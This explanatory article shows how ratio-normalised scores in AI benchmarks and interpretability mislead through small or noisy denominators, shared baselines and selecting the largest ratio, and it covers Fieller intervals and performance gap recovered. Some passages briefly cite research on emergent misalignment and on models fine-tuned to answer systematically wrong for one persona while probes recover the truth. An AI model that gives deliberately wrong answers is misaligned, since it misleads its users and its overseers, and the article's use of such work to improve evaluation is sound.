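# How ratio-normalised metrics mislead in AI benchmarks and interpretability

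## What ratio scores are and why evaluators use them

Evaluators calculate a ratio-normalised score by dividing a measurement by a reference quantity, so that results from different tasks, models or parts of a model can be put on one scale. The reference quantity may be a human's score on the same task, the score of a simpler system, the loss of a deliberately damaged model, or the distance between two anchor scores. Such scores are common in benchmarking, which measures what AI models can do, and in interpretability, which studies how a model's internal workings produce its output.

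Evaluators use ratio scores because raw results come in different units and scales, so averaging them directly would be meaningless. Video games can award points one at a time or by the thousand. Programmers time code in seconds. Researchers who train language models report loss, the penalty for giving a low probability to the text that actually came next. They usually measure it in nats. A model that gives the right next word a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 nats on that word.

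Even a single quantity can be reported in several units. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, and that average can be taken per token (the word or word fragment that a model handles as one unit), per word or per byte. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* reports that researchers found all three versions in EveryEvalEver, a collection of evaluation results. A loss of 2 nats per token gives a perplexity of 7.4 per token. If the text has 1.3 tokens per word, the same model has a perplexity of 13.5 per word on the same text.

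Accuracies all run from 0 to 1, but they can still be hard to compare because random guessing scores higher on some questions than on others. *FactoryBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests understanding of industrial machines, mixes question formats with different chance levels. A score of 0.5 is well above chance where guessing scores 0.25, but it is no evidence of skill where guessing also scores 0.5.

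Division is supposed to fix this. Dividing seconds by seconds always cancels the unit, but people also hope that division will remove the influence of whatever is in the denominator, such as task difficulty or model size. Medical researchers have the same hope for ratios like the body mass index. *Statistical considerations regarding the use of ratios to adjust data* (Allison, Paultre and colleagues, 1995) traces the habit to a wish to "normalize" or "control" for the denominator, and shows that division often fails to do so.

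### Four forms and their assumptions

Four forms of ratio score recur in AI evaluation. In the table, x is the measurement, r is the reference quantity, and the floor and ceiling are the scores that become 0 and 1 after rescaling.

| Form | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Plain ratio | x / r | An agent takes 30 seconds, the reference program 60: 30/60 = 0.5 |
| Relative change | (x − r) / r | Loss rises from 3.0 to 3.3 nats: 0.3/3.0 = +10% |
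| Gap-closed score | (x − floor) / (ceiling − floor) | Accuracy 0.60, chance 0.25, perfect score 1: 0.35/0.75 = 0.467 |
| Conditional rate | hits / cases kept | A filter keeps 60 of 100 prompts and 45 of those succeed: 45/60 = 75% |

A plain ratio is natural only if the measurement would be zero when the reference is zero. Suppose the measurement x and the reference r follow a straight line, x = a + br. Dividing by r gives x/r = b + a/r. This is the constant b if the intercept a is zero. Otherwise, the term a/r grows as r shrinks. For example, suppose an agent needs 30 seconds to start up and then takes 1.5 times as long as the reference program. On a task where the reference takes 10 seconds, the agent takes 45, a ratio of 4.5. Where the reference takes 100 seconds, the agent takes 180, a ratio of 1.8. The lower ratio makes the agent look relatively better at long tasks, but it is lower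 only because the same 30-second start-up is divided by a longer reference time.

Allison and colleagues prove that, for any linear relation between numerator and denominator, a ratio removes the denominator's influence if and only if the intercept is zero. They also give ten invented pairs of numbers in which the numerator and denominator are uncorrelated. The ratio has a correlation of −0.675 with the denominator, so dividing introduced the kind of dependence it was meant to remove.

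Researchers seldom check for this. In *Spurious Correlation and the Fallacy of the Ratio Standard Revisited*, Kronmal (1993) noted that biologists had largely ignored warnings about ratios from Pearson, Neyman and Tanner. In *Rethinking ratio-based normalization towards model-based approaches in heart weight analysis*, Oestereicher, da Silva-Buttkus and colleagues (2026) still describe proportionality as a rarely tested assumption. They found only negligible to weak correlations between heart weight and body weight in over 25,000 mice, although researchers routinely divide one by the other. Their simulations also show that using a ratio can create a false difference between two groups, or reverse a real one, when the line relating the two quantities doesn't pass through the origin.

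Some AI measurements have no natural zero. An Elo rating, which ranks models by their wins in paired comparisons, carries information only in the differences between ratings. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* sets the scale of one Elo-based evaluation by fixing DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600. Fixing it at 600 instead would leave the ranking unchanged but change every plain ratio between two ratings. The company's index combines a different Elo rating with ordinary accuracies, so it needs a floor and a ceiling for that rating. According to the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, version 5.0 of the index uses the formula (Elo − 500)/2000, cut off at 0 and 1. This sets the floor at 500 and the ceiling at 2500, both purely by convention, and converts a rating of 1500 to 0.5.

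The relative change is the plain ratio minus one, so it needs the same zero intercept. It also needs a positive reference. If a higher-is-better score rises from −2 to −1, the formula gives (−1 + 2)/(−2), or −50%, which makes the improvement look like a loss.

A gap-closed score subtracts the floor before dividing, so it doesn't depend on an arbitrary zero point. If every score is multiplied by one constant and increased by another, both constants cancel, so the choice of unit doesn't matter either. Muscle-strength researchers have tried a related correction. *Analytical approaches to account for muscle size when evaluating strength* describes subtracting the estimated intercept from the numerator before dividing, and notes disagreement over whether this makes the ratio fully independent of its denominator.

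Using a gap-closed score means assuming that the floor is where a system without the skill would score, that the ceiling represents full success, and that equal steps between them are worth the same. Human-normalised game scores, with random play as the floor and a human player as the ceiling, are a familiar example. Correcting accuracies for chance is another. Hugging Face's *Scores Normalization*, which documents a public leaderboard of language models, applies this correction to GPQA, a set of science questions with four options each. An accuracy of 0.60 there becomes 46.67 on a scale of 0 to 100, as in the table.

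Evaluators also define "chance" differently. Hugging Face uses the accuracy of a random guess, while *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) uses the accuracy of the best constant answer, which is higher when some answers are more common than others. On a yes/no task where 60% of the right answers are "yes", a model with an accuracy of 0.70 has closed 40% of the gap between random guessing and a perfect score (0.20/0.50), but only 25% of the gap between always saying "yes" and a perfect score (0.10/0.40). A calculated chance score can also be wrong. *FactoryBench* checks for this with a baseline that is not a language model, which should score about zero after the correction for chance. The baseline scored +4.3% and −0.2% on two of the benchmark's levels but +6.2% on another, which *FactoryBench* attributes to an overly generous margin for error in one question template.

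Evaluators also differ in how they treat scores below the floor. Hugging Face sets them to zero. *MuseBench* (2026), a test of how models understand audiovisual art, keeps them. With four options, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1/3, so a random guesser averages ¼ × 1 − ¾ × ⅓ = 0. If an evaluator sets every below-chance result to zero, a guesser's unlucky results no longer cancel out the lucky ones, and guessing earns a positive average.

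The conditional rate describes only the cases that pass a filter, though it looks the least misleading of the four because it is an ordinary percentage. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) had a reasonable motive for filtering, because one of their tasks was hard for the model they studied, GPT-2 small. They excluded inputs on which it barely preferred the right answers, and kept 198. Any rate computed on those inputs applies to cases where the model can do the task. Reading it as a rate for the task in general means assuming that the filter is unrelated to the outcome. When an evaluator compares two models or settings, the filter should also keep comparable cases for both.

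### Terms from interpretability

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each working on the output of those before it. The activations of a layer, or of a smaller part of one, are the numbers it computes for a given input. At the end, the model gives every possible next token a raw score, called its logit, and a fixed formula turns the logits into probabilities. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that adding 1 to all the logits would leave the probabilities unchanged. A single logit therefore has an arbitrary baseline. The logit difference, which is the logit of the right next token minus that of a chosen wrong one, avoids this problem and is zero when the two logits are equal.

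To find out which part of a model matters for a behaviour, researchers often compare a clean input, which triggers the behaviour, with a corrupted input, a near copy altered so that it does not. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, use "The Eiffel Tower is in" as the clean input and "The Colosseum is in" as the corrupted one. They run the model three times:

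1. on the clean input, saving its activations;
2. on the corrupted input;
3. on the corrupted input again, with one component's activation replaced by the saved clean value.

The third run is the patched run. If the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome" is 4 on the clean run, −2 on the corrupted run and 1 on the patched run, the patch has closed (1 + 2)/(4 + 2) = 0.5 of the gap. I invented these numbers to illustrate their formula. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) uses the same formula to study how models count letters. Hanna and colleagues apply it to circuits, which are subsets of a model's components that supposedly carry out a task. They use it because some of their tasks are measured by logit differences and others by probability differences, which have different ranges.

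The score need not stay between 0 and 1, since a patch can overshoot the clean run or do worse than the corrupted one. On prompts that the model gets wrong, the ceiling can even lie below the floor, and a higher score then means a more wrong model. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024), which studies a non-transformer language model, takes the absolute value of the denominator so that higher always means more correct. On those prompts, however, the untouched model then scores −1 instead of 1.

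Ablation, conversely, measures what the model loses when a component stops contributing. The researcher overwrites the component's activation and compares the model's performance before and after. Li and Janson (2024) describe the common versions in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. Zero ablation replaces the activation with zeros, and mean ablation replaces it with the component's average over a set of inputs. Resample ablation uses the component's value on another input, drawn at random. Heimersheim and Nanda use the same name when the other input is the matched corrupted one.

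The choice of ablation method matters a good deal for any score that uses an ablation effect as its reference quantity. Li and Janson also searched for the constant replacement value that does the least damage. They tested GPT-2 small on completing a sentence with the right person's name. For the median component, the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resample ablation and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. The same component can therefore look about nine times as important under zero ablation as under the best constant, and a score that divides by the zero-ablation effect would be correspondingly smaller than one that divides by the best constant's effect.

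*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) also reports a relative change, the fractional decrease in logit difference that a patch causes. A fall from 4 to 2 is a decrease of 50%. Heimersheim and Nanda give a reason to be careful with such fractions, which is that components mostly add to the logit difference and do not easily multiply it. A component that always adds 1 raises a difference of 1 by 100% but a difference of 5 by only 20%.

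### Two parts behind one number

A ratio can change because its numerator changed, because its denominator changed, or both. Mooldijk, Labrecque and colleagues observe in *Ratios in regression analyses with causal questions* (2024) that nobody can separate the two effects after the division. In growing children, for example, a change in body mass index may well come from height, though researchers usually read it as a change in fatness. Since ln(x/r) = ln x − ln r, halving the reference r raises the ratio exactly as much as doubling the measurement x.

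Suppose a researcher alters a model's activations at each layer and divides the effect by the effect of a random alteration of the same size. At two layers the researcher's alteration has an effect of 0.2, but the random alteration has an effect of 0.4 at the first and 0.1 at the second. The ratio rises from 0.5 to 2. A plot of the ratio by layer shows a steep climb, and readers usually can't see that the researcher's effect stayed at 0.2 while the random effect fell.

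Logit differences add to this difficulty because either logit may have moved. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a patch that merely damages the model can raise the logit difference by making the model less sure of the wrong answer. In the invented example above, a patch that left the model indifferent between Paris and Rome would move the difference from −2 to 0 and score 2/6, or 0.33. The patch would count as restoring a third of the behaviour, even though the model still would not prefer Paris. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend looking at the individual logits too.

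Both parts of a ratio may also be estimates from a sample. The standard error of an estimate is its typical distance from the true value due to limited sampling. For an accuracy p on n independent questions, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). With an accuracy of 0.60 on 400 questions, that is about 0.024, and four times as many questions would halve it. Correcting for a chance level of 0.25 divides both the standard error and the distance above chance by 0.75. The standard error rises to about 0.033 but stays the same size relative to the score, because 0.75 is a fixed number. A measured denominator has its own standard error, which also contributes to the error in the score.

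## How a small or noisy denominator distorts a ratio

The smaller a denominator is relative to its error, the more that error distorts the ratio. Suppose a researcher measures two effects on each of two tasks, each with a standard error of 0.02, and divides one effect by the other. On the large-effect task the numerator is 0.10 and the denominator is 0.20. On the small-effect task they are 0.02 and 0.04. The ratio is 0.5 on both tasks, but it is a fairly good measurement only on the large-effect task. On the small-effect task it is close to worthless, because the standard error is half the denominator and as large as the numerator.

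### The standard error of a ratio

Let N and D be the true numerator and denominator, R = N/D the true ratio, and n and d the estimates of N and D from a sample. *Which Effect of Race?* (2026), a paper on causal inference, starts from an exact identity for the error of the estimated ratio:

n/d − R = (n − Rd)/d

The top of the right-hand fraction averages zero, because N − RD = 0. The awkward part is the d underneath, which changes from sample to sample. The usual step is to replace it with the fixed number D. Only n − Rd then varies, and the ordinary rule for the variance of a difference gives

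var(n/d) ≈ (1/D²) × (var n + R² var d − 2R cov(n, d))

The variance is the square of the standard error. The covariance, cov(n, d), is positive when n and d tend to err in the same direction and zero when their errors are independent. Statisticians call this approximation the delta method. It is first-order, meaning that it ignores squares and higher powers of the errors. In practice researchers put the estimates n and d in place of N and D.

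If the errors are independent, the bracket is 0.0004 + 0.25 × 0.0004 = 0.0005 for both tasks, and its square root is 0.0224. Dividing by 0.20 gives a standard error of about 0.11 for the large-effect task. Dividing by 0.04 gives about 0.56 for the small-effect task, which is larger than the ratio itself. The researcher would need 25 times as many test questions to reduce that error to 0.11.

Some researchers treat the denominator as exact and divide the numerator's standard error by it. Franz (2007) calls this the zero-variance method in *Ratios*, a guide to confidence limits. Here it gives standard errors of 0.10 and 0.50, which are not far off because R² var d is only a quarter of var n. If the ratio were 2, R² var d would be four times var n, and the method would give less than half the correct standard error. In Franz's simulations, the method failed when the denominator varied more,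 relative to its size, than the numerator did.

A small denominator adds no noise if the researcher can calculate it exactly. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) studies why training a model on narrow bad advice can make it misbehave on unrelated questions. It compares subspaces, which are small sets of directions in the model's activations, across four domains. Their average overlap is 0.513, and the expected overlap of random subspaces is 4/5120, or 0.00078, so the ratio is 657. Dividing by this exact value doesn't change the relative spread. The six pairs of domains have overlaps from 0.479 to 0.545 and ratios from 613 to 698, all within 7% of the average. The size of the ratio still needs careful interpretation because it depends on the model's 5,120 dimensions as well as the overlap, and even identical subspaces would score 1,280.

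### Heavy tails, sign flips and bias

Replacing d with D is harmless only if the difference between them is small relative to D. On the large-effect task, d will usually be within two standard errors of 0.20, so between 0.16 and 0.24. On the small-effect task, where the standard error is the same, d will usually be between 0 and 0.08, and the approximation replaces every value in that range with 0.04. *KBF* (2026), a method for auditing which language model is behind an API, uses the delta method for a ratio of two average mismatches and states the condition that the average in the denominator must be sufficiently far from zero.

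In the extreme case, both true effects are zero and the researcher divides noise by noise. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, the ratio follows the Cauchy distribution, with density 1/(π(1 + t²)). Its curve resembles the normal curve, but its tails shrink so slowly that about 6% of values lie beyond ±10 and 0.6% beyond ±100. It has no mean or variance. Franz points out that the average of many independent Cauchy values has the same distribution as a single value, so averaging more of them doesn't make the result more precise. This matters when ratios are averaged over tasks.

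Most ratios are less hopeless than that, and Marsaglia (2006), in *Ratios of Normal Variables*, shows what happens in between. Marsaglia had met the problem in the 1960s, in estimates of the life span of red blood cells. Any ratio of two jointly normal quantities can, after a shift and a change of scale, take the form

(a + x)/(b + y)

where x and y are independent normal variables with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Hinkley (1969) disputed this on the grounds that the original ratio has five parameters and the transformed one only four. Marsaglia replies that multiplying both parts by 3 leaves a ratio unchanged, so one of the five is redundant, and notes that Hinkley published a correction in 1970.

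When the errors are independent, a and b are the numerator and the denominator, each divided by its own standard error. They are 5 and 10 for the large-effect task, and 1 and 2 for the small-effect task. In Marsaglia's formula, the ratio's density is a mixture in which the Cauchy distribution has weight e^(−(a² + b²)/2), which is about 8% for the small-effect task and less than 10⁻²⁷ for the large-effect task. Neither ratio has a mean or a variance, because a normally distributed denominator can land arbitrarily close to zero. This makes no practical difference for the large-effect task, but for the small-effect task about 1.3% of the estimates lie beyond ±10, where a normal curve with a standard error of 0.56 would put practically none.

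Marsaglia's practical rule is that the ratio is nearly normal if b is above 4 and a is below 2.256. When a is larger, as on the large-effect task, its distribution is still well behaved but can be lopsided.

The ratio can also have the wrong sign. On the small-effect task, the denominator has a 2.3% chance of coming out negative. With a true denominator of 0.03, the chance is 6.7%. The ratio jumps when the denominator changes sign. With n = 0.02, a denominator of 0.005 gives a ratio of 4 and a denominator of −0.005 gives −4, although the two denominators differ by only half a standard error. Accuracies on a finite set of questions can also tie, which makes d exactly zero and the ratio undefined. Errors in the numerator produce wrong signs more often than errors in the denominator. Counting both, the small-effect task has a 17% chance of a negative ratio, even though both of its true effects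 are positive.

One fix is to move the denominator further from zero. *On the Identifiability of Tensor Ranks via Prior Predictive Matching* (2025) adds 1.96 standard errors to the absolute value of each denominator and then restores its sign. This prevents extremely large ratios, but it also shrinks ratios toward zero, most strongly when the denominator is small relative to its standard error. The large-effect task would score 0.10/0.239 = 0.42 and the small-effect task 0.02/0.079 = 0.25, even though their original ratios were equal.

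Even without a sign flip, the estimated ratio is biased, because a denominator that is too small raises the ratio by more than an equally large error in the other direction lowers it. Take n as exact and let d be one standard error too low or too high. On the large-effect task the two ratios are 0.10/0.18 = 0.556 and 0.10/0.22 = 0.455, which average 0.505. On the small-effect task they are 0.02/0.02 = 1 and 0.02/0.06 = 0.333, which average 0.667 instead of 0.5. Carrying the approximation one step further gives the general expression

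bias ≈ (R var d − cov(n, d))/D²

For independent errors, this is 0.005 on the large-effect task and 0.125 on the small-effect task. These are averages over only the samples in which d stays away from zero, because the average over all samples does not exist. The bias shrinks in proportion to the sample size, but the standard error shrinks only with its square root, so with enough data the bias is the smaller problem. Franz reports that statisticians have proposed several corrections, but that in practice these seem to do little better than plain division.

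### Fieller's interval

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of samples. With the first-order standard error, the interval is the ratio plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. E. C. Fieller, who wrote about the problem in a 1940 paper on standardising insulin, among others, found a way to avoid dividing. His best-known statement of the method dates from 1954.

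The idea is to test candidate values of the ratio one at a time. If r is the true ratio, then n − rd averages zero, and when n and d are normal it is normal too, however small D is. So a candidate r stays in the set if n − rd is within 1.96 of its own standard errors from zero:

(n − rd)² ≤ 1.96² × (var n − 2r cov(n, d) + r² var d)

This is a quadratic inequality in r, and the coefficient of r² is d² − 1.96² var d. If d is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, the coefficient is positive and the values of r that satisfy the inequality form a bounded interval. If the coefficient is negative, the set is unbounded. With a standard error of 0.02, the threshold is 0.0392, so a denominator of 0.04 gives a bounded interval but one of 0.03 does not.

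| n | d | Ratio | First-order 95% interval | Fieller 95% set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.28 to 0.72 | 0.30 to 0.74 |
| 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.5 | −0.05 to 1.05 | 0.01 to 1.31 |
| 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.5 | −0.60 to 1.60 | −0.69 to 25.9 |
| 0.015 | 0.03 | 0.5 | −0.96 to 1.96 | every number |
| 0.10 | 0.03 | 3.33 | −1.21 to 7.88 | below −10.7 or above 1.25 |

Von Luxburg and Franz (2007), in *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios*, explain the unbounded sets with a plot. The denominator is on the horizontal axis and the numerator is on the vertical axis, so a ratio is the slope of a line through the origin. An ellipse around the point (d, n) represents the uncertainty in both, and the Fieller set consists of the slopes of all lines through the origin that meet the ellipse. An ellipse well to the right of the vertical axis gives a narrow range of slopes. If the ellipse crosses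 the vertical axis, the set includes arbitrarily steep slopes, both positive and negative. In the last row of the table, the numerator is clearly not zero, so the data rule out ratios near zero but not very large positive or negative ones. If the ellipse contains the origin, as it does when n = 0.015 and d = 0.03, every line through the origin meets it and the data rule out no ratios.

A confidence interval for a ratio sometimes has to stretch to infinity, because no method that always returns two finite limits can work in general. Gleser and Hwang (1987), in *The Nonexistence of 100(1 − α)% Confidence Sets of Finite Expected Diameter*, proved for a broad class of problems that no confidence interval can have both a finite expected length and a guaranteed chance, however small, of containing the true value. This applies to ratios because data consistent with a denominator of zero are also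 consistent with an enormous ratio. *Is the Linear Threshold Good Enough?* (2026) has the same problem when it estimates a threshold as −a/b, from the intercept a and slope b of a line, and the slope is close to zero.

The usual bootstrap doesn't help either, because its confidence limits are always finite. It redraws the sample many times with replacement, recalculates the ratio each time and takes the limits from the results. Dufour (1994) reached a similar conclusion about instrumental-variable estimates in economics when the instrument has only a weak effect. Standard intervals had zero coverage probability, and bootstrapping could not solve the problem. Franz does recommend Hwang's version of the bootstrap, which resamples Fieller's test statistic instead of the ratio and can therefore produce unbounded sets.

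Franz's guide also describes a published set of measurements in which the denominator was barely significant. Fieller's method gave an upper limit of 498, while every other method compared gave one below 10. The choice of method hardly matters when the denominator is comfortably large, and Franz considers the first-order interval and the standard bootstrap safe if the denominator's standard error is less than a third of its size. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) nevertheless uses Fieller's theorem for the percentage lift in user engagement when it tests chat models in production, which takes little computation because the bounds have a closed formula.

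Fieller's interval assumes that n and d are close to normally distributed. Kordas and Petrakos show that, under this assumption, the exact distribution of the ratio puts precisely the stated probability between Fieller's bounds. On a short benchmark, n and d may not be close to normal. The usual justification for assuming normal errors is the central limit theorem. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, a 2025 position paper, argues against relying on the theorem with fewer than a few hundred datapoints.

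Nadaf reports a ratio only when its denominator differs significantly from zero. This excludes the worst ratios, but Franz warns that the stated confidence level no longer holds for the remaining ones. Suppose the true numerator is 0.01 and the true denominator is 0.02, again with independent standard errors of 0.02. The denominator passes the test about 17% of the time, nearly always because sampling error has pushed it from 0.02 to above 0.0392. It is then about twice its true size or more, so the reported ratio averages at most 0.26, against a true ratio of 0.5. The rule is still sensible, but readers also need to know how many ratios it removed.

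### Why the largest ratio often has the weakest denominator

Researchers often calculate a ratio for many layers, components or tasks and then single out the largest. This favours ratios with small or noisy denominators, which vary the most and so tend to produce the extreme values.

Suppose ten items all have a true ratio of 0.5. Nine have the large-effect task's numerator of 0.10 and denominator of 0.20, and one has the small-effect task's 0.02 and 0.04. If all ten ratios were measured equally well, each would rank first a tenth of the time, but the small-effect item ranks first more than a third of the time. It has a 22% chance of scoring above 1, compared with about 0.02% for each of the others. It also ranks last far too often, but a researcher looking for the most important layer won't check the bottom of the ranking.

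Selecting the highest ratio from many items can exaggerate it even when all the items are equally strong. Suppose 30 items all have a true numerator of 0.04 and a true denominator of 0.08, and each denominator is estimated with a standard error of 0.02. The lowest of 30 normally distributed estimates is on average about two standard errors too low, so the smallest estimated denominator would be about 0.04. Even with no error in the numerator, that item's ratio would be about 1, double the true value. The smallest estimated denominator tends to be lower when a researcher compares more items.

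*R2M-Bench* (2026) tests whether video models keep a scene consistent when the camera returns to it. The numerator of its normalised score is the advantage of revisited scenes over a baseline, and the denominator is the model's short-range consistency relative to that baseline. *R2M-Bench* warns that a small denominator can inflate the score, and labels a high score with a low denominator a "caution case". It advises against reading close rankings without both the numerator and the denominator.

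*Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (2026) patches activations layer by layer to find where a model picks up an author's style. Its percentage recovery score is the share of the gap between the corrupted and clean runs that patching closes, and that gap can be very small. If the corrupted run scores 0.51, the clean run 0.52 and the patched run 0.53, the recovery is 200%. The paper's main figures instead use rank recovery, which is the share of cases in which the patched model still ranks a text by the right author above one by the wrong author. A near-zero gap can't inflate this share, but rank recovery doesn't measure how large the preference is. It is also a conditional rate, since it covers only the cases that the clean model ranks correctly.

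### Shared baselines and covariance

So far the errors in n and d have been independent, but in a gap-closed score they usually aren't, because the same floor is subtracted in both the numerator and the denominator. If the floor estimate is too low by chance, both will be too large. *Gas-surface scattering and collisional feedback in rarefied hypersonic flow* (2026), a physics paper, uses ratios with the same structure and checks them with Fieller sets. The numerator is A − B and the denominator is A − C, so when the errors in A, B and C are independent, the covariance between numerator and denominator is exactly the variance of A.

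For a positive ratio, positive covariance makes the estimate more precise, because part of the shared error cancels. Suppose the three scores in a gap-closed score have equal and independent errors, and the numerator and denominator each have a standard error of 0.02, as before. The covariance is then 0.0002, which reduces the bracket in the variance formula from 0.0005 to 0.0003. The standard error falls from 0.11 to 0.087 on the large-effect task and from 0.56 to 0.43 on the small-effect task. Leaving out the covariance would therefore overstate the uncertainty. If the ratio is negative, as when a patched run does worse than the corrupted one, the term −2R cov(n, d) is positive, and leaving it out would understate the uncertainty.

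Written out for a gap-closed score whose three scores each have a variance of s², the formula becomes

var(score) ≈ (s²/D²) × (1 + (1 − R)² + R²)

The 1 comes from the measurement x, (1 − R)² from the floor, and R² from the ceiling. An error in the floor therefore has little effect on R when R is close to 1, and an error in the ceiling has little effect when R is close to 0.

The numerator and denominator can also share a term without subtraction, as the true positives do in the F1 score, a common measure of classification. F1 is 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN count the true positives, false positives and false negatives. Testing every system on the same questions also creates covariance, which is useful because a run of hard questions lowers all the scores together, so the differences between them vary less. The delta-method formula in *KBF* automatically accounts for covariance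 between the numerator and denominator. For each batch of requests, it calculates the numerator minus the ratio times the denominator, then computes the standard error from the spread of these values.

Whether Fieller's set is bounded depends only on d and its standard error, so covariance between the numerator and denominator can't make up for a weak denominator. On the small-effect task, the shared floor changes the 95% set from (−0.69, 25.9) to (−3.8, 4.8), which is still too wide to be useful.

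Subtracting the same floor in the numerator and denominator can also make pure noise look like a moderate result. Suppose the floor, the ceiling and the measured system all have the same true score, with independent normal errors of equal variance, so there is no gap to close. The gap-closed score then follows a Cauchy distribution centred on 0.5 rather than 0, because swapping the floor and the ceiling turns a score of s into 1 − s, and both orders are equally likely. In a third of samples, the measured system falls between the other two and gets a score between 0 and 1, as if it had closed part of a real gap.

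## Performance gap recovered when floor and ceiling are close

Performance gap recovered (PGR) is a gap-closed score whose floor and ceiling are both measured scores of trained models. Alignment researchers mainly use it to judge how well a strong model can learn from a weaker one's labels. If the floor and ceiling models perform about equally well, PGR divides by a small difference between two noisy scores.

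### What PGR measures

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced PGR at OpenAI. They wanted to study how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and used a weak model as a stand-in for the human supervisor. Their method has three steps:

1. They fine-tune a small model on correct labels for a task, which means training it further on those examples. Its score is the weak performance.
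2. The small model labels new examples, and they fine-tune a larger model on these labels, mistakes included. The larger model is called the student, and its score is the weak-to-strong performance.
3. They fine-tune another copy of the larger model on correct labels. Its score is the strong ceiling performance.

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), which builds on this work, writes the formula as

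PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak)

A PGR of 0 means that the student does no better than its supervisor, as would happen if it copied all the supervisor's answers. A PGR of 1 means that the weak labels worked as well as correct ones. When the ceiling is above the floor, a negative PGR means that the student is worse than its supervisor, and a PGR above 1 means that it beats the copy trained on correct labels. Sampling error or a poor ceiling can push PGR above 1. Burns and colleagues intend the ceiling to represent everything the strong model knows, but in practice it is the result of fine-tuning on a limited set of examples. If the ceiling is below the floor, a student that beats its supervisor gets a negative PGR.

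The main argument for PGR is that it separates the quality of a training method from the difficulty of the task and the ability of the model. Suppose the weak model scores 60%. With one strong model, the student scores 70% and the ceiling is 80%, while with a larger one, the student scores 75% and the ceiling is 90%. The larger student scores five points higher, but PGR is 50% both times, because weak labels still produce only half of the improvement that correct labels would. Burns and colleagues needed a comparison like this because they tested 22 language tasks, chess puzzles and reward modelling (predicting which chatbot replies people prefer). For the largest students, PGR was often above 50% on the language tasks but usually only about 10% in reward modelling.

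PGR still depends on the size of the gap. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) trained image-recognition students whose ceiling was 0.74, using supervisors trained for different lengths of time. PGR was high when the supervisor was close to the ceiling and fell steadily as the gap widened. Wide gaps may be harder to bridge, but a constant gain would produce the same pattern. A two-point gain gives a PGR of 0.50 if the supervisor scores 0.70, and 0.11 if it scores 0.56. Readers need the raw accuracies to tell these explanations apart, and Burns and colleagues plot them alongside PGR.

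### Moving each score by one point

Suppose the weak model scores 60% and the student 62%. PGR is 0.10 if the ceiling is 80% and 0.67 if it is 63%, although the student has gained two points in both cases. The table shows how PGR changes when one of the three scores changes by one point.

| Change | PGR, ceiling 80% | PGR, ceiling 63% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| Floor one point lower | 0.14 | 0.75 |
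| Floor one point higher | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Ceiling one point lower | 0.11 | 1.00 |
| Ceiling one point higher | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Student one point lower | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| Student one point higher | 0.15 | 1.00 |

A one-point change moves PGR by at most about 0.05 with the 80% ceiling, but with the 63% ceiling it can make the student appear to have recovered either a third of the gap or all of it.

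Errors of this size are common. An accuracy near 60% on 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 1.5 points. If the errors in the three scores are independent, the first-order variance formula gives a standard error of about 0.10 for the PGR with the 80% ceiling (0.10) and 0.64 for the PGR with the 63% ceiling (0.67). The two-point gain is smaller than its standard error, so neither PGR is good evidence that the student has improved on its supervisor. A reader may be more likely to miss this when the PGR is 0.67, because it looks like a success.

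### Datasets with almost no gap

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) encountered this problem on two of their datasets. They fine-tuned language models to answer correctly when a prompt mentions Alice and to make systematic errors when it mentions Bob. They then trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to see whether the activations still contained the correct answer when the model answered as Bob. In the main test, they trained the probes on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones.

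They scored each probe by its AUROC, the probability that it rates a random true example above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5. The floor for PGR was the AUROC of a probe trained on Bob's labels in Bob's prompts, and the ceiling was the AUROC of a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts. The table gives the range of PGR over nine combinations of probing method and training data.

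| Dataset | Floor | Ceiling | Lowest PGR | Highest PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.26 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Sentiment | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.28 | 0.93 |
| Capitals | 0.89 | 0.93 | −8.43 | −0.93 |
| Authors | 0.64 | 0.64 | −23.80 | 5.38 |

The floor and ceiling are close on the capitals and authors datasets because the models had trouble learning Bob's errors. Bob is supposed to accept a city as a regional capital whenever it is the largest in its region, and to accept anyone who shares the author's first name as the writer of a book.

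On the capitals dataset, a PGR of −0.93 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.85, only four points below the floor. The same probing method has a PGR of 0.59 on squaring, where its AUROC is about 0.59, so it separates true from false much better on capitals, despite the negative PGR. On the authors dataset, the floor and ceiling are the same to two decimal places, so the gap is at most 0.01. The whole range of PGR there, from −23.80 to 5.38, covers at most about 0.29 of AUROC, and the rounded figures are too coarse to tell whether the ceiling is above the floor.

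In an appendix on averaging, Mallen and colleagues describe PGR as noisy and heavy-tailed when the floor and ceiling are similar. They therefore average the AUROCs before taking the differences and dividing. They also do this because they care more about the PGR of the whole population of cases than about an average of separate PGRs.

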